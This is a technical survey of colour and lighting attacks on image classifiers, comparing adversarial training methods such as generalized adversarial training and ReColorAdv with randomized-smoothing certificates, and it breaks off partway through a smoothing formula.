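# Certified Robustness and Adversarial Training Against Colour and Lighting Attacks on Image Classifiers

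## Colour and lighting attacks, and how robustness to them is counted

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as frog, ship or red fox. A colour or lighting attack changes the photograph's brightness, contrast, hue or saturation so that the classifier picks a wrong label while a person still sees the same object. The two main defences are adversarial training, which trains the network on the most damaging altered images that an attack can find, and certification, which proves mathematically that no change within a stated range alters the network's label for a given image. Each defence has its own kind of score, which is easy to misread without knowing what the attacker is allowed to do and which images count as robust.

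### The classifier and the attacker

The network receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, making 3,072 values, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full intensity). The network computes one score per class from these values and predicts the class with the highest score.

Most of the published figures come from two collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frog, ship and truck; 10,000 of them are test images. ImageNet, in its usual version, has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training photographs, which researchers commonly crop to 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values.

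*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) models an attack as a transformation φ that takes an image x and a parameter α and returns an altered image φ(x, α). The attacker can choose any α from a set known in advance, called the attack range, but cannot change pixels individually. For brightness, the range might be every shift from −0.4 to 0.4. A change like this, which is controlled by a few parameters and leaves the content recognisable, is called a semantic transformation. A guarantee has to hold both against attackers who use full knowledge of the network to search the range and against those who try values at random.

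Whoever sets the range must judge whether the object stays recognisable, because the mathematics includes no check for this.

### The formulas

*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a defence called generalized adversarial training, gives formulas for brightness, contrast, hue and saturation. The formula for gamma correction, a standard operation in image processing, comes from *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (Muravev and Petiushko, 2021). Brightness, contrast and gamma act directly on the red, green and blue values. Hue and saturation need HSV coordinates, in which hue is a position on the colour wheel, saturation is how colourful the pixel is, and value is the largest of its red, green and blue components. In the table, "clip" means that a result below 0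 becomes 0 and a result above 1 becomes 1, to stay in the range a stored image requires.

| Change | Formula | Attack range in Hsiung and colleagues | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | clip(x + b) | b from −0.2 to 0.2 | b = 0.2 takes 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Contrast | clip(c · x) | c from 0.7 to 1.3 | c = 1.3 takes 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Gamma | x^γ | not included | γ = 2 takes 0.5 to 0.25 |
| Hue | hue + δ | δ from −π to π, the whole wheel | a third of a turn takes red to green |
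| Saturation | clip(s · saturation) | s from 0.7 to 1.3 | s = 1.3 takes 0.5 to 0.65 |

The terms "brightness" and "contrast" have no standard definitions, which matters when comparing papers. Multiplying every pixel value by 1.3 both lightens the picture and stretches its contrast. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) calls this kind of multiplication "brightness" and uses "contrast" for a multiplication followed by a shift. Li, Rimanic and colleagues combine brightness and contrast as e^k(x + b), which adds before multiplying and includes no clipping, but their results table gives the same pair as (1 + c)x + b. With a contrast factor of 1.4 and a shift b of 0.2, a pixel at 0.5 becomes 0.98 under the first formula and 0.9 under the second.

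Saturation changes also come in two versions. A multiplicative change leaves a grey pixel grey because its saturation is zero, whereas an additive change, which the earliest attack used, gives it a colour. A hue shift can either wrap around the colour wheel, so that a pixel pushed past red becomes orange, or be clipped at the end of the scale, as in the formula in Hsiung and colleagues.

A gamma change looks like a brightness change, but it leaves black and white fixed and moves only the values between them, so it never needs clipping. Two gamma changes in a row are mathematically equivalent to a single one, since (x^γ)^β = x^(γβ), and some certificates depend on being able to merge two changes into one. Muravev and Petiushko point out that storing the picture with 8 bits per colour breaks this property. For example, applying γ = 2 to a dark pixel with value 10 out of 255 gives about 0.4,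 which rounds to 0. Applying γ = 0.5 should then restore the 10, but the pixel stays black. Clipping causes a similar problem for brightness changes. If two pixels at 0.85 and 0.95 are lightened by 0.2, both end at 1, and darkening them by 0.2 then leaves both at 0.8.

### The 2018 hue and saturation attack

*Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) demonstrated an early colour attack that used simple random search. It converted each CIFAR-10 test image to HSV, shifted the hue of all pixels by one random amount and the saturation by another, and left the value component unchanged. It drew new shifts until the network misclassified the image, up to a limit of 1,000 attempts. The hue could move to any point on the colour wheel. The limit on the saturation shift started at zero and grew with each attempt, up to ±1, so that the search favoured natural-looking images and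 used washed-out or garish ones only when necessary.

VGG16, a standard network with ordinary training, classified 93.6% of the unaltered test images correctly and 5.7% of the attacked ones. A single random hue shift was enough to cause a misclassification for more than 14% of images. Attempts to make the network choose a particular wrong class succeeded 35.4% of the time. When Hosseini and Poovendran retrained the network on a mixture of originals and randomly recoloured copies, accuracy under the attack rose to 69.1%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell to 89.9%.

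How far the 5.7% generalises depends a great deal on what the attacker may do. Hsiung and colleagues attacked only the hue on an undefended ResNet-50, a more recent network design. The whole colour wheel was again available, but they searched it with ten gradient steps, each nudging the hue in the direction that raises the network's error, instead of a thousand random draws. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 81.8%. The lack of saturation changes probably explains much of the difference from the 5.7%, and the different network may explain some. A weaker search may also contribute, since the gradient steps fooled 14.4% of the images that this network had got right, about the share that one random hue draw fooled on VGG16.

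The 2018 paper shows sample pictures and relies on the reader to agree that the object is still the same. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) ran the attack on ImageNet photographs and asked 74 participants to rate pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Untouched photographs averaged 0.921 and recoloured ones −1.063, so people do notice the change. However, participants rated whether someone had altered the picture, not what it showed. People can tell that a photograph of a purple frog is doctored and still recognise the frog. For semantic transformations, only recognising the object matters, and the study didn't test that.

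In the same study, the attack fooled a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against small pixel changes on just 14.2% of images. The researchers had kept only photographs that showed a single object and that the network classified correctly with high confidence, which makes the attack harder than on an ordinary test set.

Newer and larger networks do better on average. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on six families of altered images, one of which used random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness. Averaged over all six, the share of correctly classified images that a model misclassified after alteration fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. It was nearly 50% for ResNet-50 and 10.3% for the best model, DINOv2-G. Each colour change was a single random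 draw, so the result is only weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who keeps trying changes until one works, as the 2018 attack did.

### Why norm-bounded guarantees do not reach these attacks

Most research on adversarial images instead studies norm-bounded attacks, which may change every pixel value separately as long as the total change stays small. The ℓ∞ size of a change is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 0.03, and Hsiung and colleagues use 4/255 on ImageNet.

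Now brighten a CIFAR-10 image by 0.2. Ignoring clipping, all 3,072 values move by 0.2, so

- the ℓ∞ size is 0.2, or 51/255, more than six times the usual limit;
- the ℓ2 size is √(3072 × 0.2²) = 0.2 · √3072, about 11.1.

For comparison, the largest ℓ2 change that fits inside the 8/255 limit is about 1.7. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture, the same modest brightening has an ℓ2 size of about 78. A proof that covers every pixel change up to 8/255 covers brightness shifts only up to 0.03, which hardly anyone would notice.

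Raising the norm limit until it covers the brightness shift would also let the attacker change each pixel independently by that amount. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform mid-grey rectangle. The classifier can give that rectangle only one label, so it can be correct over the whole permitted set for images of at most one class, which is a tenth of CIFAR-10. Even at 0.2, the attacker can make any picture uniform if its values span no more than 0.4. A brightness attack can reach only the points along a single line through the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, with some bends where clipping sets in. Using a norm limit to cover that line means also defending an enormous region that a brightness attack cannot reach.

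Experiments show that robustness to small pixel changes does not guarantee robustness to colour and lighting changes, or the reverse. Hosseini and Poovendran's recolouring attack cut the accuracy of a well-known network adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes from 87.3% to 8.4%, hardly better than the undefended VGG16. In tests by Hsiung and colleagues on CIFAR-10, an undefended ResNet-50 scored 92.1% when the attacker could shift brightness by up to 0.2, but 0.0% against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. A ResNet-50 with ℓ∞ adversarial training scored 53.5% against the same ℓ∞ changes but only 77.0% against the brightness shifts. The latter score was lower than the undefended network's partly because the defended network was less accurate on unaltered images, at 87.0% against 95.2%. But the training had also made the network more fragile to lighting, as the brightness attack caused it to misclassify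 11.7% of the images it had got right, compared with 3.3% for the undefended network.

### Clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, certified accuracy

Fix a model, an attack range and a set of test images. The range includes "no change". Four shares are then worth keeping apart:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly.
- Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly after a particular attack has searched the range.
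- Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that it will do so over the whole range.
- Worst-case accuracy is the share that it in fact classifies correctly at every point of the range.

Worst-case accuracy is what everyone wants to know, and in general nobody can read it off directly, because a continuous range holds infinitely many settings. The other measures close in on it. If a proof covers an image, no setting in the range fools the model, so that image belongs to the worst-case survivors. If an image is a worst-case survivor, no attack that stays in the range can break it, so it also survives the particular attack that someone happened to run. Counting images at each step gives

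certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) states this chain of inequalities for norm-bounded attacks, but the argument doesn't depend on the norm, so it also applies to colour and lighting attacks. Clean accuracy is the upper bound as long as images the model misclassifies before the attack count as failures. Without that rule, accuracy under a single random change of lighting can exceed clean accuracy, because the change may correct a wrong answer.

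Some papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the model to misclassify. Accuracy under attack is roughly clean accuracy multiplied by one minus that rate. For the hue attack on the undefended ResNet-50, this gives 95.2% × (1 − 0.144) = 81.5%, close to the 81.8% that Hsiung and colleagues report.

A made-up example with ten test images and brightness shifts of up to ±0.2 shows how the numbers differ. The attack tries five settings: −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

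| Images | What is true of them | Clean | Under attack | Worst case | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | No shift fools the model, and the proof succeeds | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5–6 | No shift fools the model, but the proof fails | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | Only shifts between 0.13 and 0.16 fool the model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8–9 | A shift of 0.2 fools the model | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | The model is wrong without any shift | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
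| Accuracy | | 90% | 70% | 60% | 40% |

The published figures, 40% certified and 70% under attack, don't show that images 5 and 6 are robust and image 7 is not. Without any change to the model, a finer search would find a successful attack on image 7 and lower the upper figure to 60%. A sharper proof technique would certify images 5 and 6 and raise the lower figure to 60%, again with the same model.

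Both kinds of slack occur in practice. Muravev and Petiushko measured resistance to gamma changes by moving γ away from 1, mostly in steps of 0.01, until the classifier made its first mistake. They concede that the result may be too optimistic. This method would miss a failure between two steps, as happened with image 7 above. For certification, Maleki and Adibi tested one handwritten-digit network at one ℓ∞ limit. A quick verification method certified 14% of the images, a slower one 22%, and the two together 36%, while attacks showed that the true figure could not exceed 48%. The quick method alone would therefore have greatly underestimated the network's robustness.

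The gap can also be small. Li, Rimanic and colleagues tested one defended CIFAR-10 model on 500 images, letting brightness and contrast each vary by 40%. They certified 412 images (82.4%), and 429 (85.8%) survived their strongest attacks, which leaves 17 undecided.

Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, distinguish deterministic certificates, which never approve an image that an attack could break, from probabilistic ones, which rely on random sampling and may approve such an image with a small stated probability, such as 0.1%. If the certificates are probabilistic, the lower bound holds with high confidence but not certainty. A missing certificate is usually not evidence of weakness, because only a complete method guarantees that a successful attack exists when it rejects an image, and complete methods become too slow for networks of ordinary size.

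The ordering holds only when the model, the attack range and the test images all stay the same. A change in the range alone can outweigh the other differences. Hsiung and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 92.1% accuracy under brightness shifts of up to 0.2, while Li, Rimanic and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 42.6% under shifts of up to 0.4. The networks, attacks and test samples also differ, so the range may not explain the whole drop, and neither number is a bound on the other. Likewise, one model's certified accuracy can exceed another model's accuracy under attack without contradiction.

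An attack gives an upper bound for a certificate only if both apply to the same model. In transformation-specific smoothing, the method of Li, Rimanic and colleagues, the certificate applies to a classifier that combines a network's predictions on many randomly altered copies of the image. An attack on the network alone gives no upper bound for that certificate.

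## Adversarial training against colour and lighting attacks

Training adjusts a network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output. An altered photograph that fools the network early in adversarial training may therefore not fool it later, so the attack has to be rerun at every step.

### The objective and one training step

With φ(x, α) for the altered image and R for the attack range, adversarial training looks for weights θ that solve

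min_θ E [ max_α∈R L(F_θ(φ(x, α)), y) ].

F_θ is the network, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network becomes more wrong. L is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61. The inner maximum is the loss at the worst setting in the range for one image, E averages over the training images, and the outer minimum is taken over the weights. Madry and colleagues set out this min-max form in 2018 for norm-bounded attacks. Below, an "ℓ∞-trained" network is one trained this way against ℓ∞ changes.

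For a brightness attack, α is a single number b, and one training step with a photograph of a frog goes like this:

1. The program draws a random starting value from the range −0.2 to 0.2, say b = 0.03.
2. It brightens the frog by b, runs the network, and computes the loss and the slope of the loss with respect to b.
3. It moves b by a fixed amount in the direction in which the loss rises. If b leaves the range, it goes back to the nearest limit.
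4. After several repeats of steps 2 and 3, it changes the weights slightly so that the loss on the brightened frog, and on the other altered images in the batch, goes down.

Steps 2 and 3 are projected gradient descent (PGD). Hsiung and colleagues use seven repeats in training. They set the step size to 2.5 times the width of the range, divided by twice the number of repeats, which gives 0.071 for brightness. If b starts at 0.03 and the loss keeps rising with brightness, b moves to 0.10, 0.17 and then 0.2, the top of the range, where it stays.

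This search only approximates the maximum. If the worst brightness is 0.1, b oscillates around it and can end up most of a step away. If the loss has two peaks, b may move towards the lower one because it started nearby. An approximate worst case is often good enough for training, but a low training loss does not prove anything about the settings that the search missed.

### Generalized adversarial training

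Generalized adversarial training (GAT; Hsiung et al., CVPR 2023) extends this to several transformations applied in sequence. The attacker may change hue, saturation, contrast and brightness within the ranges in the table of formulas above, and rotate the image by up to 10° in either direction. Training also includes ℓ∞ pixel changes within the limits given earlier for each dataset.

The image passes through these changes one after another, and the program runs PGD on each change's own parameter before going on to the next. The order affects the resulting image. Take a pixel at 0.9, a contrast factor of 1.3 and a brightness shift of −0.2. With contrast first, the pixel is clipped to 1 and then drops to 0.8. With brightness first, it drops to 0.7 and then rises to 0.91. The order also affects how often the combined attack succeeds. On ImageNet, changing the contrast and then altering pixels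 fooled an ℓ∞-trained network on 58.2% of the images it had classified correctly, against 48.8% in the reverse order, probably because a later contrast change disturbs a pixel pattern tuned to the earlier image.

Five changes can be ordered in 120 ways and six in 720, too many to try for every image, so Hsiung and colleagues use gradients to choose the order. They keep a square table of weights, with a row for each position in the sequence and a column for each change, in which every row and column adds up to 1. At each position, the program blends all the altered versions of the image according to that row's weights and passes the blend to the next position. The loss on the final blend varies smoothly with the weights, so the program can adjust them to raise the loss, then rescale the rows and columns. It then converts the weights into a definite order in which each change appears once.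 Hsiung and colleagues call this the scheduled order, as opposed to a random one.

Scheduling the order of the changes strengthens the attack more than it improves training. Against the five changes without pixel noise, an undefended ResNet-50 kept 59.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under random orders and 44.2% under scheduled ones. Under the same scheduled attack, a GAT network kept 66.0% when trained with random orders and 66.6% when trained with scheduled ones. With pixel noise added, scheduled training had a clearer lead, at 21.8% against 18.8%. The GAT figures below are for random-order training, the only kind that Hsiung and colleagues ran on ImageNet.

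GAT starts from an ℓ∞-trained network because training from scratch against so many changes was unstable. Most of the networks fine-tuned this way were also more accurate on unaltered images than those trained from scratch.

### One transformation at a time

The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50 networks. "All five" is the scheduled attack with hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation.

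| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained | CIFAR-10, GAT | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, ℓ∞-trained | ImageNet, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 87.0 | 82.3 | 76.1 | 62.4 | 60.0 |
| Brightness | 92.1 | 77.0 | 80.1 | 69.2 | 53.6 | 57.7 |
| Contrast | 93.7 | 79.9 | 79.7 | 71.8 | 55.9 | 58.1 |
| Saturation | 94.0 | 84.8 | 80.8 | 72.5 | 58.4 | 58.1 |
| Hue | 81.8 | 70.8 | 81.2 | 50.9 | 38.1 | 51.0 |
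| Rotation | 88.1 | 79.5 | 78.3 | 68.2 | 51.0 | 56.5 |
| ℓ∞ pixel changes | 0.0 | 53.5 | 42.7 | 0.0 | 33.5 | 25.2 |
| All five | 44.2 | 21.3 | 66.0 | 20.6 | 9.0 | 38.9 |

The undefended network is the most accurate of the three on both datasets when only brightness, contrast or saturation is attacked. GAT does at least as well only against hue changes, and the ImageNet result there is a tie, since GAT's 51.0% varied by 2.5 points between runs.

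The main reason is that GAT lowers accuracy on unattacked images, by 12.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.1 on ImageNet. The attack success rate is a fairer measure of the training's effect. On ImageNet, the brightness attack succeeded 9.5% of the time against the undefended network, 14.6% against the ℓ∞-trained one and 3.9% against GAT. GAT also had lower rates than the ℓ∞-trained network for hue (17.7% versus 39.9%) and contrast (3.3% versus 10.8%).

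Even by this measure, GAT has little benefit on CIFAR-10 except against hue attacks. The hue attack fooled the undefended network on 14.4% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 1.6% for GAT. The brightness attack succeeded on 3.3% for the undefended network and 2.8% for GAT. GAT did worse against the contrast attack, which succeeded on 3.3% of images compared with 1.6% for the undefended network. Training can improve little against these modest lighting changes on their own because they rarely fool an undefended network.

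SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits cropped from street photographs, is a useful third case because colour gives almost no information about which digit a picture shows. GAT with a larger network (WideResNet-34) scored 93.4% on unaltered images, only two points below the undefended network. Because this gap was so small, GAT roughly matched the undefended network under the brightness attack, at 92.1% against 92.2%. Under all five changes, GAT scored 82.8% and the undefended network 68.7%.

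### All five together

On ImageNet, GAT's accuracy before any attack is 16.1 points lower than the undefended network's. The five-change attack lowers the undefended network's accuracy by 55.5 points and GAT's by 21.1, which leaves GAT 18.3 points ahead. The brightness attack alone lowers them by only 6.9 and 2.3 points, so GAT is still 11.5 points behind.

Hsiung and colleagues also added the changes one by one on ImageNet. The figures come from a separate run, so the undefended network ends at 21.1% instead of 20.6%.

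| Changes open to the attacker | Undefended | GAT | GAT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 60.0 | −16.1 |
| Hue | 50.9 | 51.0 | 0.1 |
| Hue and saturation | 45.8 | 48.2 | 2.4 |
| The same, with rotation | 33.4 | 44.5 | 11.1 |
| The same, with brightness | 25.8 | 42.2 | 16.4 |
| The same, with contrast | 21.1 | 38.9 | 17.8 |
| The same, with ℓ∞ pixel changes | 0.0 | 11.8 | 11.8 |

Adding rotation, which is not a colour or lighting change, produces 8.7 of the 17.8 points of lead. The shares would differ if the changes were added in another order. Still, the headline result of 38.9% against 20.6% overstates what GAT gains against colour and lighting alone. The lead was 2.4 points with hue and saturation, and the table has no row for the four colour and lighting changes without rotation.

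Whether GAT improves average accuracy also depends on how often attacks happen. If a share p of ImageNet pictures arrives under the full five-change attack and the rest arrive unaltered, the undefended network's accuracy is 76.1 − 55.5p percent and GAT's is 60.0 − 21.1p percent. The two are equal when p is about 0.47; on CIFAR-10, they are equal at about 0.37. An operator who expects a few hostile images among thousands of ordinary ones would get more correct answers from the undefended network. Someone who must not be fooled on a particular image, such as a photograph submitted to get past a filter, has more reason to accept GAT's lower accuracy on unaltered images.

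Hsiung and colleagues plotted the loss on sample images against each parameter to see what had changed inside the range. GAT's curves were flatter and lower than those of the other two networks. The min-max objective is meant to produce this result, but plots of selected images can't show how common it is.

### How much of the gain comes from the search

Training a network on randomly recoloured and relit images would take far less computation than searching for the worst ones. To test this approach, Hsiung and colleagues applied the changes to the CIFAR-10 training set with random settings and in random orders, then ran regular adversarial training on the altered images. They started from a WideResNet-34 trained with TRADES, a form of ℓ∞ adversarial training that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and attacked images.

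The TRADES network kept 8.1% accuracy under the scheduled five-change attack. After further training on the randomly altered images it kept 47.5%, and GAT kept 67.8%, so random changes produced about two-thirds of the improvement and the search produced the rest. The search's share may be overstated, because the researchers generated the random images in advance, and fresh random draws throughout training would have shown the network a wider range of changes. The starting network also mattered, since a network with ordinary training kept only 28.5% accuracy after further training on the same random images, slightly below the 29.9% of an undefended network that had never seen them.

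Instead of following gradients, an attacker could try every combination of parameter values on a grid. With K values for each of N parameters, that takes K^N tries, or 100,000 for ten values of five parameters. Gradient search with ten steps per parameter and five random restarts takes 5 × 10 × 5 = 250 steps, though each requires more computation than a single classification. In a test that applied the transformations in one fixed order, Hsiung and colleagues found that gradient search fooled the networks more often than the grids they tried, since a grid misses everything between its points. This advantage depends on having many parameters. For brightness alone, a few hundred evenly spaced values would cover the range finely with little computation, and would avoid the local maxima where gradient search can get stuck.

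The mismatch between pixel robustness and colour robustness also affects how networks rank. Researchers usually measure ℓ∞ robustness with AutoAttack, a set of four automated attacks. Among the WideResNets that Hsiung and colleagues compared, one called AWP had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, at 56.2%, but only 7.9% under the five colour, lighting and rotation changes. The undefended network scored 0.0% under AutoAttack and 29.9% under the five changes.

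They also ranked the ten leading CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for ℓ∞ robustness, by robustness to AutoAttack and to their composite attack. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.36 when the composite attack used random orders and 0.38 when it used scheduled ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because with ten networks a correlation has to reach about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The rankings from the random and scheduled versions of the composite attack agreed even less, with a correlation of 0.16, which suggests that the ten networks were too close together for any ranking to be reliable.

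### Training against free-form recolouring

GAT's colour and lighting changes have one parameter each. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, introduced ReColorAdv, a much more flexible attack. It uses a single function to map each colour in the image to a new one, so two pixels of the same red must change to the same new shade, but reds and greens can change differently. The attack stores the new colours for a grid of 16 × 32 × 32 reference colours and interpolates for the colours in between. PGD adjusts the grid, with a penalty if similar colours move in very different directions.

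ReColorAdv permits only small shifts. In CIELUV, a colour system in which distances roughly match the differences people see, it can change lightness by up to 6 on a scale of 0 to 100, while GAT's largest brightness shift moves a mid-grey by about 19. But ReColorAdv's grid has 49,152 adjustable numbers, sixteen times the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. That much freedom puts it somewhere between a semantic transformation and a norm-bounded attack, which probably explains why ℓ∞ training helps a lot against ReColorAdv but not against brightness shifts.

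Two later studies use the same attack on CIFAR-10 with the same limit. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, proposed training against every change that people would barely notice. They approximate human judgement with LPIPS, a distance between two images based on a neural network's internal activations. The inner maximum is then taken over all images within a set LPIPS distance of the original. In a study with online participants, the LPIPS distances of different attacks, measured with an older network, AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed the changes. Perceptual training can measure the distance with AlexNet or with the network being trained.

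In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) start with a network trained against one attack and fine-tune it as new attacks appear. During training, they add a penalty on the distance between the network's class scores for the original and attacked images.

| Year and network | Trained against | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ReColorAdv |
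|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, ResNet-32 | Nothing | 92.2 | 3.0 |
| | ReColorAdv | 88.7 | 45.8 |
| | ℓ∞ changes | 84.8 | 50.6 |
| | ℓ∞ changes, with TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 |
| 2020, ResNet-50 | Nothing | 94.8 | 0.4 |
| | ReColorAdv | 93.4 | 65.0 |
| | ℓ∞ changes | 86.8 | 54.5 |
| | Perceptual changes, own distance | 82.4 | 71.0 |
| | Perceptual changes, AlexNet distance | 71.6 | 67.5 |
| 2025, WideResNet-28-10 | ℓ2 changes | 91.2 | 44.9 |
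| | ℓ2 changes, with penalty | 89.4 | 65.5 |
| | Four attacks in turn, with penalty | 87.6 | 72.4 |

Part of the rise from 45.8% to 72.4% comes from differences in the networks and the tests, not from better defences. Laidlaw and Feizi searched for 300 steps when testing, while Dai and colleagues searched for 20.

In 2019, training against the colour attack gave less protection than training against pixel changes. A year later, with a larger network, training on ReColorAdv instead beat ordinary ℓ∞ training by about ten points. The gap was much wider on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where ReColorAdv training reached 69.3% and ℓ∞ training reached 37.5%. Perceptual training reached 45.1% there, so its lead on CIFAR-10 didn't carry over to larger photographs.

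Colour-only training also had little effect on accuracy on unaltered images. Laidlaw and colleagues found a drop of 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, while on ImageNet-100 the colour-trained network scored 90.1%, against 89.1% for the undefended one. This suggests that GAT's large loss of clean accuracy comes mostly from the ℓ∞ changes in its training. In tests by Hsiung and colleagues, the ℓ∞-trained ImageNet network had already dropped to 62.4%, and GAT was only 2.4 points lower. Someone worried only about colour and lighting may therefore lose less accuracy by leaving ℓ∞ changes out of training.

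But a network trained against colour attacks resists little else. On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues measured the share of images that a network classified correctly under every one of five attacks: two kinds of norm-bounded change, slight warping, distortion through JPEG compression, and ReColorAdv. The colour-trained network scored 0.0%, and the perceptually trained one scored 32.5% even though its training had used none of the five.

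Perceptual training has limits. The researchers' strongest attack within the LPIPS distance cut that same network's accuracy to 2.4%. *R-LPIPS* (2023) reports that perceptually trained networks are highly vulnerable when the attacker works within a different distance, a version of LPIPS hardened against manipulation. Perceptual training also doesn't cover changes that people notice but that don't stop them from recognising the image. Under Hsiung and colleagues' five-change attack, the two perceptually trained CIFAR-10 networks kept 17.5% and 12.2% accuracy, less than the undefended network's 44.2%.

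Converting images to greyscale does not defend a classifier against colour attacks. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a network that does this before classifying each image. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.3% on unaltered images to 4.1% under ReColorAdv, because the attack can also change how light each colour is.

Fine-tuning on a new colour attack can undo earlier protection. Dai and colleagues took a network already trained on ℓ2 changes, then warping, then ℓ∞ changes, and fine-tuned it on ReColorAdv alone. Its accuracy under ReColorAdv rose from 63.5% to 69.0%, but its accuracy under ℓ∞ changes fell from 41.6% to 29.6%. In a second network, trained with the earlier attacks mixed in and the penalty added, ℓ∞ accuracy stayed at about 36.5%. This second network already scored 72.2% under ReColorAdv before training on any colour attack, and colour training added only 0.2 points.

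### Training over every hue

A network can become robust to hue shifts by learning to ignore colour. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, found this in robot-control models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into arm movements. They trained one of these models, SmolVLA, on images with random changes to hue (over the whole colour wheel), saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. In a simulated test, the model then did as well on grey images (90.5% of tasks completed) as on colour ones (89.8%).

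When a real robot arm had to pick a red or blue ball as instructed, the model with the extra training succeeded in 48.8% of trials under normal light, compared with 78.8% for a model without it. In nine out of ten failures, it grasped the ball of the wrong colour. When Watanabe and colleagues left hue alone and varied only the other four properties, the success rate rose to 95.0% under normal light and 88.8% under a hostile coloured spotlight. A second model, π0.5, gained much less from the same change, reaching 51.3% under normal light, compared with 47.5% without any extra training. The method is adversarial training only in a loose sense, because the researchers chose the lighting at random instead of searching for the worst case.

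GAT also trains over the whole colour wheel, and a hue attack fools its network on only 1.6% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. One would expect this result if the network had stopped using hue, but the published scores don't show whether it has or whether it uses colour well. Ignoring hue would hardly matter on CIFAR-10, where Laidlaw and Feizi's greyscale network was only about four points less accurate than their colour one. It could matter more on ImageNet, which has separate classes for the red fox and the grey fox. An attack that can shift hue by any amount can remove the evidence a person would use to tell such classes apart, producing images that no classifier should be expected to get right. Some of the hue failures on ImageNet may be of this kind.

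### What training costs and what it delivers

GAT computes 42 gradients before every weight update, because it runs seven search steps for each of six changes. On CIFAR-10, training a ResNet-50 on eight Nvidia V100 processors took about 16 hours when the changes were applied in random order and 28 hours when the order was scheduled. Training on ImageNet took about three days on 64 processors, or roughly 4,600 processor-hours, not counting the ℓ∞ training that produced the starting network.

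Some variants of adversarial training take less time. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, adapting one CIFAR-10 network to four attacks in turn took 27 hours. Training from scratch on the worst of the four for each image took 61 hours and protected slightly more images against all four (37.4% compared with 34.9%). *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) saves time by training on a deliberately weak attack with few search steps. It covers face recognition under edits to features such as age, pose and expression, not colour. Accuracy still rose by up to 28.6 points against the full-strength attack, and by up to 46.3 points against another attack not used in training.

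All of this extra computation happens during training. The trained network classifies an image in one pass, as fast as an undefended network of the same design, whereas a smoothed model has to classify many altered copies of each image.

Adversarial training gives the owner a fixed set of weights and a record of the attacks they have withstood, but no proof of robustness for any image. That record depends on how the attack searches for parameters, as another experiment by Hsiung and colleagues shows. They repeated the five-change attack on CIFAR-10 but adjusted all the parameters at once instead of one after another. The joint search fooled GAT on 9.0% of the images it had classified correctly, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 75%. The one-by-one search, with the same network and ranges, fooled it on 19.8% and lowered the accuracy to 66.0%, and a better search could lower it further.

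## Certificates from averaging over random brightness and contrast changes

Randomized smoothing changes the classifier so that a whole range of brightness shifts can be certified without testing each one. The smoothed classifier makes many randomly altered copies of the image, runs the original network on each, and returns the most common class. A small change to the image only slightly changes which copies are likely, so its effect on the vote is also small. If one class wins by a wide margin, a short calculation gives the size of the change an attacker would need to overturn the result.

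### Smoothing with pixel noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard version in 2019, for noise added separately to every pixel value. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, restate the theorem. Each noise value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the network picks class A for a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, then the smoothed model returns A for every image whose ℓ2 distance from the original is less than

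σΦ⁻¹(p).

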